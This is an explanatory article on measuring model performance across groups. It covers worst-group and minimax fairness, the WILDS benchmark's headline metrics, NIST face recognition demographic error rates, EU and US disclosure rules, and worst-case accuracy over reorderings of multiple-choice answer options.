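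Choosing the model that performs best on its worst group is known as minimax fairness. Its usual moral basis is Rawls's difference principle. Rawls argued that people choosing the rules of their society without knowing their place in it would protect the worst position. The economist John Harsanyi replied that people with an equal chance of being anyone would maximise the average instead. Rawls was also writing about a society's basic institutions, so his argument is stronger for a model that helps decide who gets medical care or a loan than for a photo classifier.

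A more practical argument is that poorly served users leave. Hashimoto and colleagues argued in 2018 that this can create a loop, in which a group that gets bad results shrinks, contributes less training data and then gets worse results. Suppose each month the users of model A stay with a probability equal to its accuracy for their group (96%, 90% and 60%), and nobody new joins. After five months, 82% of group 1 remains but only 8% of group 3, and group 3's share of users has fallen from 1% to 0.1%. Average accuracy has risen from 95.1% to 95.6% only because most of the people the model served worst have left. With model B, 44% of group 3 would remain. The loop requires users who can leave and a developer who retrains on data from those who stay, so it fits a voice assistant better than a hospital.

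### Levelling down and other objections

The next table adds two models, G and H, to the earlier example, in which the three groups make up 90%, 9% and 1% of cases.

| | Model A | Model B | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 96% | 94% | 86% | 84% |
| Group 2 | 90% | 92% | 86% | 84% |
| Group 3 | 60% | 85% | 86% | 84% |
| Average | 95.1% | 93.7% | 86.0% | 84.0% |
| Largest gap | 36 points | 9 points | 0 points | 0 points |
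| Worst group | 60% | 85% | 86% | 84% |
| Half average, half worst | 77.6% | 89.4% | 86.0% | 84.0% |

Model H has no gap between groups but is worse than B for every group. Choosing H over B would be levelling down, a term the philosopher Derek Parfit used in his objection to valuing equality for its own sake. Real selection scores can have this effect. On a dataset with 60 classes, Yang and colleagues lost 27.2 points of worst-group accuracy by choosing the checkpoint with the smallest gap between classes, and 5.3 points by choosing the one with the highest worst-class accuracy. Pfohl and colleagues warn that training a model to equalise performance often improves performance for no group and can worsen it for all of them.

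Levelling down is an objection to scoring models by the gap between groups. Worst-group accuracy would never rank H above B, because a model that is worse for every group also has a lower minimum. But it does rank G above B, even though in 10,000 cases G makes only one fewer error than B in group 3 and 774 more in the other two groups. Worst-group accuracy is also unaffected by differences in accuracy above the minimum, so a model that scored 94%, 85% and 85% would tie with B despite being seven points worse for group 2.

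A Pareto condition resolves the tie. It rules out any model that another candidate matches in every group and beats in at least one. Comparing the second-lowest groups whenever the lowest ones are equal, a rule called leximin, has the same effect. Neither helps with G, which is better than B for group 3, so the developer has to decide how much the other groups should give up for that gain. (With 100 cases in group 3, a one-point difference is well within sampling error, and a developer could reasonably treat B and G as tied there too.)

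A mixed score makes the exchange rate explicit:

(1 − λ) · average accuracy + λ · worst-group accuracy

Model B has the highest mixed score of the four for any λ between about 5% and 89%, so people who disagree widely about λ can still agree on B. The mixed score is also the lowest possible average accuracy if a share 1 − λ of future cases has the present mix of groups and the rest could come from any group. Another option is to set a minimum accuracy for every group, such as 80%, and choose the model with the best average among those that meet it, which is again B.

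A score that mixes average and worst-case performance protects groups only if the worst case is taken over groups. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) tested a training objective that mixed the mean loss with a smoothed maximum over individual cases. Mean accuracy was 89.9% but worst-group accuracy was 18.5%, even though the weight between the two terms was chosen by worst-group validation accuracy.

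The developer can sometimes avoid the trade-off if the system knows a case's group when it makes a prediction. Using model A for group 1 and model B for the others gives accuracies of 96%, 92% and 85%. The average, 95.5%, is higher than A's, and the minimum equals B's. The algorithm in *Shaky Prepend* builds such combinations automatically. It starts with one predictor and switches to another inside a group if the improvement there, multiplied by the group's share of the data, is large enough. Multiplying by the share makes it harder for a few noisy cases in a small group to trigger a switch. This approach needs candidates that are better for particular groups, and in the clinical comparison, models trained separately for each group rarely were.

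## How do benchmarks, audits and laws use these scores?

A developer comparing its own models can switch to another score at any time, but public benchmark organisers, auditors and lawmakers have to write down their requirements because they use them to rank or judge other people's models. Benchmarks specify exact formulas, while the laws and guidance on group results mostly call for developers to report them without specifying a formula.

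### The headline scores in WILDS

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets in which the test cases differ from the training cases in a way that happens in practice, such as a change of hospital or year. They worked with experts in each field to choose a headline score for each dataset, so the scores differ. These are seven of them:

| Dataset | Task | Headline score | Reason for it |
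|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | Land use in satellite images | Accuracy in the worst of five world regions | Some regions have far less data than others |
| CivilComments | Toxicity of online comments | Lowest accuracy among 16 combinations of identity and label | Models may treat the mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity |
| Amazon | Star ratings from the text of reviews | 10th percentile of accuracy across users | Performance should be consistent across users |
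| PovertyMap | Wealth of an area from satellite images | Lower of the urban and rural correlations | Predicting wealth within either kind of area is hard |
| iWildCam | Animal species in photographs | F1 score, averaged equally over species | Rare and endangered species matter most |
| Py150 | Next word of computer code | Accuracy on class and method names | Programmers ask for these most often |
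| Camelyon17 | Tumours in tissue images | Average accuracy at a new hospital | Developers want to use the model beyond the hospitals that supplied its data |

F1 combines precision with the share of a species' photographs that the model finds. Only the first four scores measure the worst results. The iWildCam score is an equal-weight mean, the Py150 score covers one important group, and the Camelyon17 score is a plain average over cases from a new place.

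The Amazon score shows why a benchmark might avoid the minimum. Suppose a model is 72% accurate for each of 1,000 users, and each user has 75 test reviews. By chance alone, the lowest measured accuracy would be about 55% and the 10th percentile about 65%. Noise therefore lowers the percentile less than the minimum. With standard training, Koh and colleagues measured 71.9% accuracy on average and 53.8% at the 10th percentile. If users had about 75 reviews each, noise would explain only a point or two of that gap, because most of the variation between users would be real.

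PovertyMap needs separate scores for another reason. Cities tend to be richer than the countryside, so a model that could only tell urban areas from rural ones would still get a positive overall correlation with wealth. Its correlation would be zero within each group, so its headline score would also be zero.

In CivilComments, each of eight identities, such as "Muslim" or "female", has one cell for toxic comments and one for harmless ones. A model that calls more comments toxic gains accuracy in the toxic cells and loses it in the harmless ones. Worst-cell accuracy is therefore low for models that are much too strict or much too lenient, and a developer can sometimes raise it by moving the threshold, as in the earlier example of blond hair. Standard training gave 92.2% accuracy on average and 56.0% in the worst cell. The worst-cell score also varied more between training runs, with a standard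 deviation of 3.6 points, compared with 0.1 for the average.

### How much of a low score comes from the shift?

Koh and colleagues also wanted to know how much each shift had reduced accuracy. Comparing a model's scores on old and new cases doesn't measure this, because the new cases may simply be harder. Wheat plants, for example, are harder to count where farmers grow them close together. When the researchers had enough data, they therefore trained a second model on a mixture of old and new cases and tested both models on the same new cases.

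For the satellite images, the model trained only on older images scored 32.3% in its worst region, and the one trained on the mixture scored 48.6%. The 16.3-point difference is a reasonable estimate of how much the shift lowered the worst-region score. Some of the first model's errors were therefore avoidable in principle, although a developer working before 2013 could not have trained on images from 2016.

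The estimate for CivilComments is weaker. The researchers subtracted the worst-cell accuracy from the average and got a gap of 36.2 points, but some of that gap may exist because the comments in the worst cell are hard for any model. The ten gaps are also a poor guide to how often shifts hurt performance, because the researchers included only datasets with a large drop and left out several real shifts that caused little or no drop.

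Robust training raised the worst-cell score on CivilComments from 56.0% to 70.0%. On the other nine datasets it scored below standard training, although some of the differences were within the noise. In most of these datasets, the test cases come from places or users absent from the training data. Doing better on the worst hospital in the training data, for example, does not necessarily help at a new hospital.

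Version 2.0 of WILDS adds unlabelled data to eight datasets but keeps the labelled data and metrics, so older results remain comparable. Other researchers have covered cases that the original lacks. Liu and colleagues added shifts in tabular census and traffic data, and Yang and colleagues compared scores for selecting models across four types of shift. Marchenko and Somov replaced the separate cells in CivilComments with balanced accuracy for each identity.

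### Face recognition errors by group

The US standards agency NIST tests face recognition software from companies around the world. In a one-to-one test, an algorithm gives two photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. A false match links photographs of two different people, and a false non-match fails to link two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes more false non-matches.

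NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports false matches and false non-matches separately. For false matches, it divides people into 50 groups, using five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes, and compares photographs of different people from the same group. Each algorithm uses one threshold for everybody, set to give an overall false match rate of 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000. The results include the rates for the best and worst groups, the ratio between them, and several measures of spread. For false non-matches, NIST compares only regions of birth.

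An international standard for biometric tests, ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024, requires two summaries. One is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. It is 0 when every group has the same error rate and approaches 1 when one of many groups has nearly all the errors. The other divides the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean of all n groups' rates:

max e_i / (e_1 · e_2 · … · e_n)^(1/n)

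Suppose four groups have 1, 1, 1 and 100 false matches per 100,000 comparisons. The geometric mean is 3.2, so the ratio of the worst group's rate to the mean is about 32. With the arithmetic mean, 25.75, the ratio would be only 3.9, because the worst group raises the mean it is compared with. With four groups, the ratio to the arithmetic mean can never exceed 4.

Neither ratio shows how many errors people face. Multiplying every group's false match rate by ten would leave the ratio unchanged, and raising the rate only in the groups with the fewest false matches would improve it. A buyer should read the ratio alongside the worst group's rate, which NIST also lists.

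Error rates can differ greatly between groups. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, shows one algorithm with a false match rate of about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65, about 220 times its rate of 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35. Both rates are higher than the overall rate of 1 in 33,000, probably because the overall figure includes pairs of people who differ in sex, age or region and are easier to tell apart.

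According to NIST, false match rates vary much more between groups than false non-match rates do. Poor lighting or a badly placed camera can cause false non-matches, but false match rates vary between groups even when the photographs are good. NIST attributes this variation to training data that lack variety and to developers who do not train their software to equalise the rates. Some developers have reduced the differences since 2019, when NIST published a report on 189 algorithms.

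### Searching a database

Small false match rates become important when software compares one photograph with a large database. *Face Recognition* (Grother, June 2026) reported results of such searches for people who were not in the database. The search wrongly returned somebody for 1 in 16 East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 East European men.

These rates depend on the database as well as the algorithm, because a larger group offers more people to confuse with the person in the photograph. NIST's test database has 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. If a search makes a separate comparison with each entry, and nearly all false matches are with people from the same group, the false match rate is roughly

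share of searches with a false match / number of people from that group in the database

One of NIST's examples is a search error rate about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women. Another is a rate 19 times as high for West African women. After allowing for the size of each group, the ratios are about 60 and 50. The original figures would suggest that the software was far worse for East Asian women, but most of that difference came from whom the database contained. (Some algorithms do not compare the photograph with every entry, so the formula does not apply to them.)

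The harm also depends on the use. At an airport gate, most travellers are in the database, and staff check a document by hand when the software misses a match. At a stadium that searches for banned visitors, almost nobody is in the database, so false matches affect bystanders. NIST recommends setting the threshold to limit false matches in the worst-affected group. This applies the worst-case criterion directly, but it makes the software miss more true matches in every group.

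NIST publishes these results but does not certify products or set a maximum acceptable error rate for a group. A buyer or regulator has to set that limit.

### Model cards and reports on language models

Developers began to publish results by group more routinely after Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, a year after the *Gender Shades* audit. A model card is a short document that accompanies a model and describes its intended uses, data and performance. Mitchell and colleagues recommended reporting results for each factor separately, such as age or skin type, and for combinations of factors. They did not set a minimum score or say how many cases a group needs.

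This format suits a classifier with one task and a test set that records who is in each photograph. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, whose developer often does not know who wrote each question. The developer can instead group questions by language, topic or the people they mention. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, for example, gives a separate score for each language on a knowledge test. For BBQ, a test of social bias, it reports overall accuracy without separate results for each social group, so readers cannot tell which group's questions the model answered least accurately.

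### European and American rules

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has two provisions on group performance for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Under Article 13, the provider's instructions to organisations using the system must include, "when appropriate, its performance regarding specific persons or groups of persons" on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Under Annex IV, the technical file that the provider keeps for the authorities must state the expected overall accuracy and "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons".

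These are duties of disclosure. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act sets no numerical minimum, either overall or for any group. A provider of model A in the earlier example could meet the reporting duty by stating that the model is 60% accurate for group 3, though the authorities might still object that this is too low for the system's purpose. The two provisions let the provider decide which groups to report, and they don't require it to give confidence intervals or publish the results.

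Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, most duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI medical devices. The draft recommends that manufacturers report performance for subgroups defined by characteristics such as sex, age, race, ethnicity and disease severity. It also recommends checking whether performance differs between clinical sites and between types of equipment. The draft includes a sample model card for users.

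The FDA's draft guidance recommends disclosure and sets no threshold for subgroups. FDA guidance is not legally binding, but it still influences manufacturers because the agency reviews many devices before they go on sale and can ask for more evidence.

American regulators can also act after a system has caused harm. In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. As NIST notes, the commission reported that the chain's system had produced thousands of false matches.

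### Worst accuracy over the order of answers

Some tests of language models take the worst case over versions of the same question. An evaluator can reorder the options in a multiple-choice question without changing its meaning. A model's answer should not depend on the order, but many models change their answers when the options move. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (Goliakova, Renard and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which reordering the options changed GPT-4's accuracy by up to 50 percentage points between the best and worst cases. Newer models may be more stable.

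Let a be the correct answer to a question and m_j the model's answer when the options are in order j. With k orders, Goliakova and colleagues compare two scores for each question:

average accuracy = (1/k) Σ 1[m_j = a]

worst accuracy = 1 if m_j = a for every j, and 0 otherwise

They then average each score over the questions. A model can have an average accuracy of 50% because it answers half the questions correctly in every order, or because it answers every question correctly in half the orders. Its worst accuracy is 50% in the first case and 0% in the second. The difference matters to a user who sees each question only once, because the correct answers in the first case do not depend on the order.

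Worst accuracy can be lower than the model's score on any single version of the test. In the second example, the model might score 50% on each version but get different questions wrong each time. Its worst accuracy is still 0%, because that measure uses the most damaging order for each question separately. An evaluator who only wants to know how badly a model could do on one published version should use the lowest version score instead.

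Worst accuracy also depends on the number of orders tested, because adding an order can lower it but never raise it. Four options have 24 possible orders. If a model had an independent 95% chance of being right in each order, its worst accuracy would be 81% over four orders and 29% over all 24. Real errors are not independent, so the drop is usually smaller, but scores based on different numbers of orders are still not comparable.

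Goliakova and colleagues tested whether a few orders of the answer options could replace the full set. They ran ten models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on 17 tasks and recorded how often each model changed its answer across every possible order. They then calculated scores that need less compute because they use only the cyclic orders, which put each option in every position once. The table compares three of these scores.

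| Score from cyclic orders | R² with changes of answer over all orders | R² with accuracy in the original order | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.877 | 0.987 | 0.932 |
| Worst accuracy | 0.923 | 0.961 | 0.942 |
| Share of questions with a changed answer | 0.953 | 0.897 | 0.925 |

They recommend worst accuracy for evaluators who care about both stability and accuracy, but the evidence is fairly weak. Its lead over average accuracy is only 0.010 and depends on weighting the two goals equally. With only two orders, the original and its reverse, average accuracy led by 0.932 to 0.915. Worst accuracy is also linked to stability partly by definition, since a question can count as correct only if the answer never changed in the orders tested.

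The probability that a model gave to the correct answer takes less computation to measure and did nearly as well. It had an R² of 0.894 with changes of answer, and adding more orders did not improve this. An evaluator who can see a model's probabilities may therefore learn most of what they would learn from worst accuracy by running only the original test. These results come from small models that chose an answer by the probability of its label, and may not hold for large models that reason in writing first.

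The same definition works for rewordings if m_j is the answer to the jth wording. Goliakova and colleagues did not test this, but they cite a study in which replacing "have" with "include" in a question changed models' performance. Rewordings need more care than reorderings because no list of them is complete, whereas a program can list every order of four options. A rewording can also change the meaning slightly, so that a different answer may be correct.

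### Versions of a question and groups of people

A worst case over versions looks for the most damaging form of each question and leaves the mix of questions alone. A worst case over groups keeps each question as it is and looks for the group of people or topics with the lowest score. The two can favor different models. Suppose a test has 900 questions on medicine and 100 on law, and two models have these results:

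| | Model J | Model K |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, average over orders | 95% | 90% |
| Medicine, worst order for each question | 93% | 60% |
| Law, average over orders | 50% | 90% |
| Law, worst order for each question | 50% | 60% |
| Whole test, average over orders | 90.5% | 90.0% |
| Whole test, worst order for each question | 88.7% | 60.0% |
| Weakest topic, average over orders | 50% | 90% |

Model J rarely changes its answer when the options are reordered, but it does poorly on law, and a worst-order score for the whole test barely shows that weakness. Model K is about equally accurate on both subjects but often changes its answer when the options are reordered. An evaluator who cares about both problems can calculate worst-order accuracy for each subject and take the lower score, which is 50% for J and 60% for K.

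The two failures also affect users differently. If answers depend on the order of the options, any user may get a wrong one, and asking again with another order may reveal the problem. If a model is weak on law or in Amharic, the same users get poor answers whatever order they use. The distinction is less clear for rewordings, because people with different dialects or levels of education may phrase the same question differently. If one group tends to use a wording that the model fails on, the evaluator should score that wording separately, since an average over all wordings would hide the failure.
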